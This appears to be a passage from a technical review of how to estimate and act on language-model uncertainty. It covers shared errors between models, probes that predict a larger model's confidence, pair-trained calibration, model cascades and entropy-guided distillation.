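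Models from different companies can still make the same errors. On HELM, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested as judges, errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). A checker from a different family is still worth trying, since even same-size pairs from different families can detect many errors.

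Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate that they provide as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their ten judges, five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.206 and so were worth about 3.5. On Colombian law, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote had no way of telling which.

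You can't tell how many errors two models share from how often they agree. Two independent models that are each 80% accurate agree on 65.3% of four-option questions, and the dependent pair in the example agrees on 65.6%. But only 2% of the answers the independent models agree on are wrong, compared with 15% for the dependent pair.

Users therefore need some questions with trusted answers. They can run both models on these questions, keep the ones where the models agree, and count how many of the agreed answers are wrong. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to calibrate some of their methods. In the example, the models would agree on about 66 of 100 questions and be wrong on 10 of those, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 26% for the error rate when they agree. The interval is wide, but it excludes the 5% expected if the models' mistakes were independent.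 With 400 questions, it narrows to about 11% to 20%.

The questions should resemble the ones the models will face in use. The result applies only to the pair of models tested, and Kim and colleagues likewise advise calibrating each combination of model and judge separately. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, so they are worth reading one by one.

For an individual answer, the best protection is a source that doesn't depend on either model. Someone who suspects that a Rust package is invented can look it up in the public package registry, however many models recommend it. A citation from a model offers this protection only after someone has read it. In a subset of the written answers that Manrique and colleagues studied, only 53% of the numbered legal provisions the models cited were correct, and 45% were real but didn't support the claim. The source should also be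 as close to the original record as possible. If both models learned the composer's birth year from the same mistaken web page, checking that page will only confirm the error, but a birth register could correct it.

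## Can the small model predict the large model's confidence without running it?

The small model can predict the large model's confidence to some extent. Every comparison so far requires a second model, which may be expensive to run or unavailable. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore tested whether the small model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to a prediction, indicate how confident the large model will be. The activations usually did so on carefully selected tokens, but on ordinary text the same approach found only a small share of the tokens where the large model was confident.

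The impossibility result of Tomov and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it covers only scores calculated from a model's output probabilities.

### Training a linear probe

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes one of these lists as input. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

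P(epistemic-like) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. If w·h + b is 2, the probability is 0.88, and if it is −2, the probability is 0.12. A linear probe does very little computation, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations in an accessible form.

Ahdritz and colleagues labelled tokens by the large model's entropy and trained probes to predict the labels from the small model's activations at the same positions. They didn't change the small model. Activations from the middle of the network worked best, such as those from layer 16 of 32 in LLaMA 7B. A slightly more complex probe, with one hidden layer of 2,048 units, did only a little better.

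Once the probe is trained, nobody has to run the large model again. The probe uses activations that the small model already calculates, so it adds almost no computation.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

A probe could score well without detecting missing knowledge, for example by simply estimating the small model's own entropy. Using only tokens in the 2-to-3-bit band prevents this. As a further check, the researchers retrained the small model's output layer on the large model's predictions and used the entropy of the new output as a score. This gave AUROCs of 0.63 with LLaMA 30B as the large model and 0.66 with LLaMA 65B, well below the probes' results.

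The researchers also balanced the labels for each preceding token. To check that this worked, they gave a probe only the small model's representation of the preceding token before any layer had processed the context. The probe's AUROC was 0.54, close to chance.

Finally, a probe might pick up patterns specific to Wikipedia. The researchers trained the probes on Wikipedia articles and then tested them, without further training, on computer code, proceedings of the European Parliament and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. These are the AUROCs for linear probes on middle-layer activations:

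| Test text | LLaMA 7B, predicting 30B | LLaMA 7B, predicting 65B | Pythia 1.4B, predicting 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia, using only the small model's entropy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The probes did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text but still outperformed the small model's entropy, which scored between 0.51 and 0.61 on those texts.

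The result didn't depend on one large model either. A probe trained on LLaMA 30B's labels predicted LLaMA 65B's labels with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for a probe trained on the 65B labels. Post-training didn't remove the signal from the small model. A probe on the chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted Llama 2 70B's labels with an AUROC of 0.90, the same as for the base version.

The evidence is less clear for Pythia. Ahdritz and colleagues treat the results from a model's first layer as a rough upper limit on what a probe could achieve with shallow cues, since the model has done little processing at that point. They found that the first layer of Pythia 1.4B already held enough information to separate the labels. Some of what the Pythia probes detect may therefore be simple patterns in the words.

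### Why the scores fall on ordinary text

The tests above were easier than practical use because they contained equal numbers of both labels and left out tokens where the large model's entropy was in the middle range.

When the researchers put the middle cases back and used a single boundary at 1 bit, the linear probe for LLaMA 7B and 65B had an AUROC of 0.83, and its accuracy fell from 85% to about 75%. Most of the added errors were close to the boundary, where accuracy was about 50%. This is unsurprising, because entropies of 0.95 and 1.05 bits get opposite labels despite being nearly the same.

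The balance between the labels matters even more. Suppose a probe labels 85% of the tokens in each group correctly. Here is what happens to its warnings as epistemic-like tokens become rarer:

| Tokens tested | Epistemic-like tokens flagged | Other tokens flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 epistemic-like, 500 other | 425 | 75 | 85% |
| 100 epistemic-like, 900 other | 85 | 135 | 39% |
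| 20 epistemic-like, 980 other | 17 | 147 | 10% |

The probe is equally good in all three rows. Its AUROC would be the same, because AUROC compares one token from each group and ignores how common the groups are. A stricter cutoff would reduce the false alarms but would also miss more of the tokens the user wants to find.

Ahdritz and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested unbalanced Wikipedia tokens from the same 2-to-3-bit band. They trained probes to estimate the large model's entropy and counted any estimate below 1 bit as a flag. With LLaMA 65B as the large model, the probe with a hidden layer had a precision of 0.70, meaning that the large model's entropy was below 1 bit for 70% of the flagged tokens. Its recall was 0.14, so it flagged only 14% of the tokens where the large model's entropy was below 1 bit. The linear probe had similar precision, 0.69, but a recall of only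 0.02.

The researchers tried to find more of these tokens by training the probe on the rare cases more often and penalising estimates that were too low. Recall rose to 0.27, but precision fell to 0.49. They describe their method as having high precision and low recall on unbalanced data, and say it needs more work before practical use.

A flag from such a probe is therefore useful evidence that a larger model would know more, but the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that it wouldn't. The probe also can't assess tokens outside its band. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* reports near-zero average entropies, so some small models may rarely produce a token inside that band.

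### Offering the model one of its own guesses

Training a probe still requires the large model at the start. Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training and no large model, which they call the in-context learning test. It rests on the guess that a model is more easily swayed by a hint when it lacks knowledge than when it knows that many continuations are possible. The test has five steps:

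1. Give the small model the text so far and note its most likely next tokens.
2. Write out the text again with one of these guesses at the end, as if it came from another document.
3. Add a marker that separates documents, followed by the original text without the guess.
4. Measure the small model's entropy for the next token.
5. Repeat this with the other guesses and keep the lowest entropy.

Suppose the text is "Vänern is the largest lake in" and one of the guesses is "Norway". The model reads "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", then the marker, then "Vänern is the largest lake in". If it now puts nearly all its probability on "Norway", its entropy is low and the test counts its original uncertainty as missing knowledge. The test measures only how readily the model accepts the hint, even if the hint is false, as it is here. By contrast, a model that knows that many words can follow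 "Sweden has beautiful" should still be unsure after reading the hint "Sweden has beautiful lakes".

The researchers first checked that a language model can learn to copy selectively. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions made of ones and zeros, each with a one-digit answer. Questions beginning with 0 had random answers that stayed the same throughout training, so the model could memorise them, while questions beginning with 1 got a new random answer every time. In the examples they present, the model initially gave both possible answers about the same probability. When the prompt also contained the question with an answer, the model moved towards that answer if the question began with 0, even if the answer was wrong, and kept its original prediction if the question began with 1.

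This shows that selective copying is possible, but the task was much easier than one using real text. The first digit always identified the kind of question, whereas a Wikipedia article has no such label.

On real Wikipedia text, the test worked moderately well. With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the test predicted the larger models' labels with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's own entropy. With LLaMA 30B as the small model and LLaMA 65B as the large one, the AUROC was only 0.61. These evaluations used balanced labels and left out the middle cases, so the scores are comparable to the probes' 0.93 and 0.94.

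The separator strongly affected the results. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.68 with LLaMA's usual start-of-document marker, 0.62 with only an end-of-document marker and 0.56 with no marker at all. The researchers included the marker because another document could supply a missing fact, so the hint should look like new evidence from elsewhere.

The choice of hint mattered less. The test still had an AUROC of 0.61 when the hints were ten random tokens instead of the model's own guesses, so it may measure the model's general tendency to copy hints more than its judgement of whether a particular guess is plausible.

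The test failed on the Pythia models, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54 on Wikipedia, no better than those of the small model's entropy. Pythia models tended to repeat the hint whatever the text was, so copying was no guide to their knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect this is because of how the training data marked boundaries between documents, but they didn't establish it. Probes did work on Pythia, so its activations contain information that its copying doesn't show.

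### What do the internal signals show?

The probes show that a small model's activations can be used to predict where a stronger model will be confident. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that language models in this sense "know what is *knowable*". But the labels come from the large model, so the results don't show that the small model's activations indicate whether a question really has one right answer.

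If both models lack a fact, the label is "aleatoric-like", and a probe trained on such labels learns to classify some missing facts as open questions. The same problem can make a correct signal look like an error. In one failure of the in-context learning test, the text breaks off partway through the birth and death dates of Anastas Ngjela. LLaMA 30B's prediction was uncertain, so the label was "aleatoric-like". LLaMA 7B readily copied the hint, as we would expect from a model that lacks a fact, so the test's result didn't match the label. But a date of death has one right answer, so the small model's behaviour was arguably a better guide than the label.

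Passages that the large model has memorised cause errors in the other direction, and the small model contains no information about which passages those are. So even a perfect probe would only reproduce the result of running the large model, including its mistakes.

Using LLaMA 65B instead of LLaMA 30B as the large model did not substantially change the results. Both models are now old, and Ahdritz and colleagues wanted to try much more capable ones. They published their code, so others could repeat the experiment with current models.

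Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly looked for related signals using labels that don't come from a larger model. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions already labeled as ambiguous or clear, and found that a small number of neurons carried much of the signal. The medical classifier of Liu and colleagues relies on a similar finding, that a linear probe can separate clear questions from vague ones. These probes aren't trained on a larger model's errors, but they detect underspecified questions rather than missing knowledge.

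A probe that predicts a model's confidence doesn't necessarily detect its errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applied linear probes to Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the model answered multiple-choice questions. The probes explained up to 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure of the model's confidence, but they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the confidence measure itself.

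Probing a model may still be better than asking it for its confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes on a forecasting model recovered well-calibrated confidence, which the model's stated probabilities distorted. Such probes would help with overconfidence, but even well-calibrated confidence doesn't show why a model is unsure. In the tests by Tomov and colleagues, probes also gave unreliable estimates of epistemic uncertainty on MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*.

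Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, replace the large model with an imaginary one: the small model itself, given the best possible prompt. They define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence from this ideal model's distribution to the actual one, and prove that it can't exceed

2‖W‖ · ‖h\* − h‖

where h and h\* are the final activations of the actual and ideal models and W is the matrix that turns activations into scores for each token. Nobody can find the best possible prompt, so the researchers estimate the gap from three features of the activations: whether the model relies on the supplied text, understands it and answers honestly. They need only a small number of labelled examples to locate these features.

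The method predicted errors better than existing methods on questions about a supplied text, where the prompt already contains the facts. It is less suited to questions answered from memory, because the ideal prompt has to be the same for every question and so can't include every fact the model never learned. The ideal model would therefore lack those facts too.

### Why a second answer helps

Another option is to change the small model's training data. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson and colleagues train a model on pairs of independent answers. They compare the model to a student who can peek at someone else's answer. Peeking helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

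A short calculation shows what the second answer adds. Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and let p be the true probability of a particular answer, which may vary from question to question. With one answer per question, we can learn only the average of p. With two independent answers, both are that answer with probability p² on each question, so the share of such pairs is the average of p². This gives the variance:

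variance of p = average of p² − (average of p)²

For fair coins, two flips both land heads 25% of the time, so the variance is 0.25 − 0.5² = 0. For the trick coins, if heads and tails are equally common, two flips both land heads 50% of the time, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25. This equals the model's mean squared error when it forecasts 50%, since the forecast is off by 0.5 on every trick coin. Johnson and colleagues prove that the variance equals the mean squared error for any model that is calibrated on pairs.

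No second answer is necessary once the model is trained. The model proposes an answer, reads it as if an expert had given it and predicts what a second expert would say. The confidence score is

C = P(answer) / P(same answer again, after seeing it once)

Suppose the model is asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and it splits its probability evenly between insulin and cortisol. It has learned from other pairs that experts agree on questions like this one, so after reading "insulin" it gives "insulin" a probability of 1. C is then 0.5. If the model is instead asked to name a desert animal, gives "camel" a probability of 0.2, and doesn't change that after reading "camel", C is 1. The probability of "camel" is low because the question has several right answers.

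If the model is calibrated on pairs, C also gives an upper limit on the share of the model's answers that the true distribution would never produce. This limit is the average of 1 − C. In the diabetes example the limit is 50%, and the model does answer "cortisol" half the time.

The procedure resembles the in-context learning test, which also shows a model its own guess and checks whether the model copies it. But pair training teaches the model when copying is justified, because a model that copied everything, as Pythia does, would do badly in training whenever two experts gave different answers.

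Johnson and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images that at least 50 people each labelled. The spread of the labels shows how ambiguous each image really is. A good method should estimate how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. In a harder version, the researchers added more classes and scrambled the middle of each image:

| Method | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
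|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Disagreement among eight models | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Treating all uncertainty as missing knowledge | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The ensemble's estimate didn't change when its actual error nearly tripled, because the eight models kept agreeing. The pair-trained model's estimates stayed close to the truth in both versions, and it classified the original images as accurately as the ensemble.

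They also trained a 19-million-parameter language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". Early digits appeared more often than later ones, so the model learned them better. They then sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. Among statements with similar confidence scores, the share of false ones was usually slightly below the limit of 1 − C. Filtering by the score removed false statements at least as well as filtering by probability or by agreement between samples.

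The calibration wasn't perfect. C should never exceed 1, but it sometimes did, and for a few malformed statements it reached 10,000 or more. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to make calibrated predictions about whole sequences of text, which would presumably be even harder for a general-purpose model.

The two answers also have to be independent. If one website copied its answer, a desert animal, from another, the pair would match because of the copying, and a model trained on many such pairs would treat a question with several right answers as a gap in its knowledge. If the experts all share a false belief, the method treats that belief as true.

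### Using more than two answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from pairs to any number of answers. In its example, a model predicts from X-rays whether broken bones need a cast, and gives each scan in a large group a 50% chance. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly don't. As with the coins, a second doctor's opinion on each scan would tell these cases apart.

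Their model predicts a mixture of distributions instead of a single one. For the ambiguous scans, the right mixture contains only "50%", and for the clear scans it is half "100%" and half "0%". The model has higher-order calibration if, among all the cases that get the same mixture, the true distributions occur in those proportions. The average entropy of the distributions in the mixture is then the aleatoric part of the model's uncertainty. The rest, which is the mutual information used to score ensembles, is the epistemic part. Both kinds of scan have 1 bit of total uncertainty, which is all aleatoric for the ambiguous scans and all epistemic for the clear ones. The researchers prove that if a model is calibrated in this way, the aleatoric part is correct on average over all the cases with the same prediction. It may be wrong for an individual scan, since the model can't tell the scans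 in a group apart.

For yes-or-no questions, two opinions per case are enough if we measure uncertainty by 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, because this equals twice the chance that two opinions differ. Entropy can require more opinions. Suppose half the scans in one group have a 25% probability of a yes and half have 75%. In another group, three quarters of the scans have 50%, an eighth have 0% and an eighth have 100%. The average entropy is 0.81 bits in the first group and 0.75 bits in the second, but two or three opinions per scan would produce the same mix of results in both. It takes four opinions per scan to tell the groups apart.

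The simplest way to achieve this calibration is to group cases that get similar predictions from an ordinary model, collect several labels for each case and use the observed mix of labels as the new prediction. On CIFAR-10H, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as the number of labels per image rose, and using more than two clearly helped. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty mainly showed objects from odd angles or very close up, though people found them easy. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor-quality pictures that people disagreed about.

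Applying this to language is difficult because, with k answers per question, the data required can grow as the number of possible labels to the power k. Two answers drawn from 10 labels have 100 possible combinations, while two single-token answers drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens have about a billion. Johnson and colleagues avoid listing the combinations by having a language model generate the second answer after the first, but they don't have the same direct way to correct the model's calibration afterwards.

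It also isn't always possible to collect several answers to the same question, because some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues suggest that when a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the large model could provide as many answers as necessary. The small model could then learn which of its uncertainties the large model shares. But the large model's distribution would again stand in for the true one, so its gaps would carry over to the small model, as they do with the probes.

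*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains small models in a similar way, using an ensemble or another teacher that makes many different predictions for each text. The student outputs a distribution over probability distributions, so in one forward pass it can represent how much the teacher's predictions disagree as well as their average, whereas an ordinary student keeps only the average. On text classification, the students' accuracy and uncertainty estimates were comparable to their teachers'.

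Matching a teacher's uncertainty is useful only if the teacher's uncertainty is accurate, and ordinary calibration tests don't check that. In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a stricter test that compares a model's reported epistemic uncertainty with how far its predictions spread around the truth. Methods that predicted about equally well differed substantially on this test.

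## What should be done in each case?

The two models' entropies aren't enough to choose a response, so the table has a column for what a user might learn by rewording the question, asking for a full list of answers or checking a source.

| Models' confidence | What else the user knows | Action | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both confident, same answer | nothing more | give the answer | both models share the error |
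| Both confident, different answers | only one answer can be right | check a source, or use the large model's answer if an error would do little harm | the small model was right |
| Small model unsure, large model confident | the question is clear | defer to the large model | the large model is wrong, or leaves out other right answers |
| Small model confident, large model unsure | only one answer can be right | check a source | the check was unnecessary because the small model has specialist knowledge |
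| Both unsure | the question's readings have different answers | ask the user to clarify | the user gets a needless question |
| Both unsure | the question is clear and has several right answers | give several answers, or any one if the user needs only one | the list includes wrong answers |
| Both unsure | only one answer can be right | retrieve a source | the source is wrong or off the subject |
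| Both unsure | only one answer can be right, and no source is available | abstain, or try a stronger model | the user loses an answer that would have been right |

An underspecified question calls for a clarification whatever the entropies are, because both models may have settled on one reading.

Models are poor at choosing the action themselves. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* tests this with 650 questions that a model can't yet answer. The model should search if a document is missing, ask the user if the question is ambiguous, and reason step by step if the reasoning is too hard. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly in 55% of cases, and GPT-4o in 49%. Calling every question ambiguous would score about 38%. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions, but only 19% of those with a missing document and 20% of those that needed better reasoning, so it would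 often ask the user when a search would have been enough.

In the paper's proposed method, the model first writes a follow-up question. If the question has one factual answer, the system should search for it. If it has several possible answers, like "Which series do you mean?", the system should ask the user, because only the user can settle it. If the model just repeats the original question, it probably hasn't understood the problem and should reason further.

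### When is it worth calling the large model?

A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes only some queries to an expensive one. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for when to pass a query on. For a given query, let e_S be the small model's chance of being wrong and e_L the large model's. Let c be the cost of calling the large model divided by the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does $2 of harm and a call costs 10 cents, c is 0.05.

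Keeping the small model's answer has an expected cost of e_S, and deferring has an expected cost of e_L + c. Deferral therefore pays only if

e_S − e_L > c.

Suppose the small model splits its probability evenly between insulin and cortisol, so e_S is 0.5, and the large model is wrong 5% of the time on such questions. Calling the large model then reduces the expected number of wrong answers by up to 0.45, which is worth up to 90 cents in the example. If the large model would also be wrong half the time, as it might be about an obscure composer's birth year, the call is worth nothing.

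The small model's entropy can be the same in both cases, so a rule based only on that entropy treats them alike. This leads to needless deferrals on open questions. A small model that answers Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33% is unsure, but both answers are right, so a large model can't do better. If a benchmark accepts only one of these names, both models will often be marked wrong, and deferring still won't help.

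Suppose the small model is unsure about 100 questions. On 40 of them it lacks a fact, and deferring to the larger model cuts the error rate from 0.5 to 0.05. The other 60 are open questions, and deferring changes nothing. Deferring all 100 therefore avoids 18 errors, the same number as deferring only the 40. If each call to the larger model counts as 0.2 errors, the 100 calls count as 20 errors, which is more than they avoid, while the 40 calls count as 8.

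Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the small model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer to the large model if the large model is equally likely to be wrong on every question. They also show cases where confidence fails, using image classifiers. In one experiment, they gave random labels to the training images in up to 25 of 100 classes, so neither model could do better than chance on those classes. Deferring when confidence was low still sent these images to the large model. A small network whose only input was the small model's probabilities learned not to send them, which made the cascade more accurate at many deferral rates. Confidence also failed when the large model was a specialist in dogs, because the rule sent it pictures of other things.

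Learning from the small model's outputs has a limit, however. If the large model's probabilities were exactly right, predicting the large model's confidence would be the task the small model was already trained to do, so an accurate small model's outputs would add little.

### Do cascades gain from considering both models?

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula for how much the small model's confidence score improves on deferring the same number of questions at random. Let a_S and a_L be the two models' accuracies. Let A_S and A_L be the AUROCs with which the score separates each model's right answers from its wrong ones. Averaged over all deferral rates,

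gain in accuracy = a_S(1 − a_S)(A_S − ½) − a_L(1 − a_L)(A_L − ½).

Suppose the small model is 60% accurate, the large one is 80% accurate and A_S is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the large model's errors, A_L is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 percentage points. If the same questions tend to be hard for both models and A_L is 0.7, the gain drops to 4 points, so a score that is good at finding the small model's errors can still be a mediocre guide to deferral.

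Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks. The best two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, and allowing more than two models added at most 0.43. Two kinds of learned score used the same inputs, embeddings of the question and answer, but had different training targets. One predicted whether the current model was right, and the other predicted how much the next model would improve on it:

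| Benchmark | Gain when trained on the current model's correctness | Gain when trained on the next model's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Considering the next model helped on four of the five benchmarks, but it didn't always beat simpler scores. On SimpleQA, an untrained score based on average token entropy gained 8.2 points. All these figures measure final accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether the deferred questions involved missing knowledge.

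A cascade is meant to avoid running the large model on every question, so it needs another way to decide when to use that model. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (Warren and Dras, 2025) trains a tiny model to predict the large model's confidence from the text of the question. Warren and Dras ran LLaMA-2 70B once on a training set, sorted its answers into ten groups by entropy, and used each group's accuracy as the tiny model's training target. A classifier then combined this prediction with signals from the layers of LLaMA-2 13B, the small model, to find questions that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right. On multiple-choice questions, this reduced deferrals to the large model by up to 42.5%, but the result doesn't identify the causes of uncertainty.

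Gorbett and Jana also tried cross-model perplexity as a basis for deferral, sending a question to the large model when the small model's answer had high perplexity under the large one. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models deferral closes, averaged over all deferral rates. If the small model is 60% accurate, the large one 80% and the cascade 74%, the share is 0.7. On MMLU it averaged 0.80 for cross-model perplexity and 0.55 for the small model's own entropy. The paper puts random deferral at 0 on this scale, but its formula gives 0.5, so the small model's entropy was only slightly better than random deferral. The measure doesn't count the compute needed for the large model to read every answer. Gorbett and Jana also tested how well perplexity detects errors, apart from its effect on final accuracy.

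Other recent systems still rely on one model's uncertainty. *ReDAct* (2026) applies deferral to agents, which act in several steps. The small model proposes each action, and the large model takes over the step if the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The small model could therefore be uncertain only because several actions are equally good, in which case calling the large model wouldn't improve the result.

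### Which single tokens should the large model write?

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens per answer, and a small model may need help with only a few of them. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) looked for those tokens using two DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They had the small model predict each of 7.6 million tokens in the large model's reasoning, and its top choice differed from the large model's for 10.8% of them.

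The researchers then tested whether each difference mattered. The large model completed the sentence from each of the two tokens, and Qwen2.5-72B compared the results. If the sentences differed in meaning, logic or conclusion, the researchers called the token divergent. Otherwise they called the difference neutral, as with "let's" and "let us". Only 4.9% of all tokens were divergent, so more than half of the disagreements were neutral.

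Next, they trained a small network to spot divergent tokens from the small model's outputs alone and hand them to the large model. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, the results were:

| System | Accuracy | Tokens written by the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 12% | none |
| Hand over tokens predicted to differ | 40% | 14.4% |
| Hand over tokens predicted to diverge | 55% | 12.4% |
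| Large model alone | 57% | all |

This experiment tests how to interpret disagreement between the models. Separating harmless differences from harmful ones raised accuracy by 15 points, or only nine problems, while using the large model slightly less. The small model's entropy averaged 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as elsewhere, so its uncertainty was also informative. But the labels only mark whether a token changes the argument, so they can't be used to determine whether the small model lacked a fact.

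R-Stitch, one of five routing methods compared in *TokenRouter* (2026), switches from the small model to the large one when the small model's entropy rises above a threshold, and switches back when the large model's entropy falls to that threshold or below. Where many continuations are fine, both models have high entropy, so the large model keeps writing even though it has little to add. A rule meant to find missing knowledge would instead switch back when the large model's entropy is also high. *TokenRouter* describes a system for running such methods efficiently and doesn't test what the entropies mean.

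### What should the small model learn from the large one?

If the small model lacks knowledge that the large one has, another remedy is distillation, which trains the small model on the large model's outputs. Comparing the two models' entropies suggests where to concentrate the training.

Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, used it to choose questions from MMLU-Pro. They subtracted the average entropy of two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters from the entropy of a small model with 3 to 4 billion. The larger the difference, the more often the small model trained on that question, using worked solutions from DeepSeek V4. Each round also included 256 answers without any reasoning. Averaged over three small models, the final accuracies were:

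| How the researchers chose questions | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 55.1% | ± 0.8 |
| By the small model's entropy | 55.9% | ± 1.4 |
| By the difference in entropy | 57.2% | ± 1.0 |

Choosing questions by the difference in entropy beat choosing them at random, but its advantage over using the small model's entropy alone is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Ordinary distillation reached 51.6%, so adding the short answers produced much of the improvement. The study doesn't test whether the small model lacked the knowledge to answer the chosen questions.

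Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, apply the same idea to single tokens. They multiply the training signal at each token by

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−(H_S − H_L)/τ)),

where H_S and H_L are the small and large models' entropies and τ sets how sharply the weight responds. With τ = 1, a token with entropies of 2 and 0.16 bits gets a weight of 0.86. A token at which both entropies are 2 bits still gets 0.5, so the method turns down the signal from open tokens without removing it. When the researchers added only this weighting to ordinary distillation from Qwen2.5-14B to the 1.5-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points on four benchmarks and by 1.9 points on a test of following instructions. Their full method raised the score on MATH from 18.1 to 26.1, but other components produced nearly all of that.

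Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, give a reason to doubt this use of the large model's entropy. They found that it was nearly constant from token to token and no help in choosing what to train on. That may be why Kim and Baek's weighting added so little. The divergence between the two models' distributions was more useful, especially where the small model was confident. These are accuracies on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, after training on different tokens:

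| Tokens used for training | Qwen3, 8B teaching 4B | Llama, 70B teaching 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.7% | 71.0% |
| Half, favouring high entropy in the small model | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Half with the highest combined score for entropy and divergence | 79.1% | 74.7% |
| Half with the lowest combined score | 72.3% | 67.4% |
| 10%, where the small model is confident but the large one disagrees | 76.1% | 70.4% |

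The confident tokens in the last row would never trigger a check based on the small model's entropy, yet training on them alone nearly matched training on all tokens. On travel-planning tasks, training on 20% of tokens chosen this way did better than training on all of them (12.6% against 11.7% with a 14-billion-parameter teacher). *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports that a small model kept improving when it trained only on tokens it had chosen with high confidence. A common training objective gives such tokens little weight because updates shrink as the small model becomes more confident, even if the large model disagrees.

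These experiments come closer to testing this interpretation, since they compare tokens with and without disagreement. But they still measure accuracy after training, which doesn't show why a token was useful. It could supply a fact, correct a calculation or pass on the large model's style.

Some methods don't use a larger model. In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters only on the 25% of tokens that surprised them most. The models improved on the kind of task they were trained for, but got worse at others until the researchers added a second objective for the remaining tokens. Surprise is a rough guide to missing knowledge, because an unusual but valid word is surprising too. The researchers checked it against how much randomly altered copies of the same model disagreed, but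 that is also a doubtful measure of missing knowledge.

### How should the thresholds be set?

Every rule in this section depends on a definition of "unsure". The safest way to choose one is to run both models on a sample of questions that come from the intended task and have trusted answers. Open and underspecified questions should be about as common in the sample as in real use, and the answer key should list every right answer.

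Suppose the small model is unsure about 200 of 400 sampled questions. The user groups those 200 by the large model's entropy and counts each model's errors:

| Large model's entropy | Questions | Small model's errors | Large model's errors | Errors avoided per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 bits | 80 | 44 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 to 1 bit | 40 | 20 | 12 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 2 bits | 50 | 25 | 22 | 0.06 |
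| Above 2 bits | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

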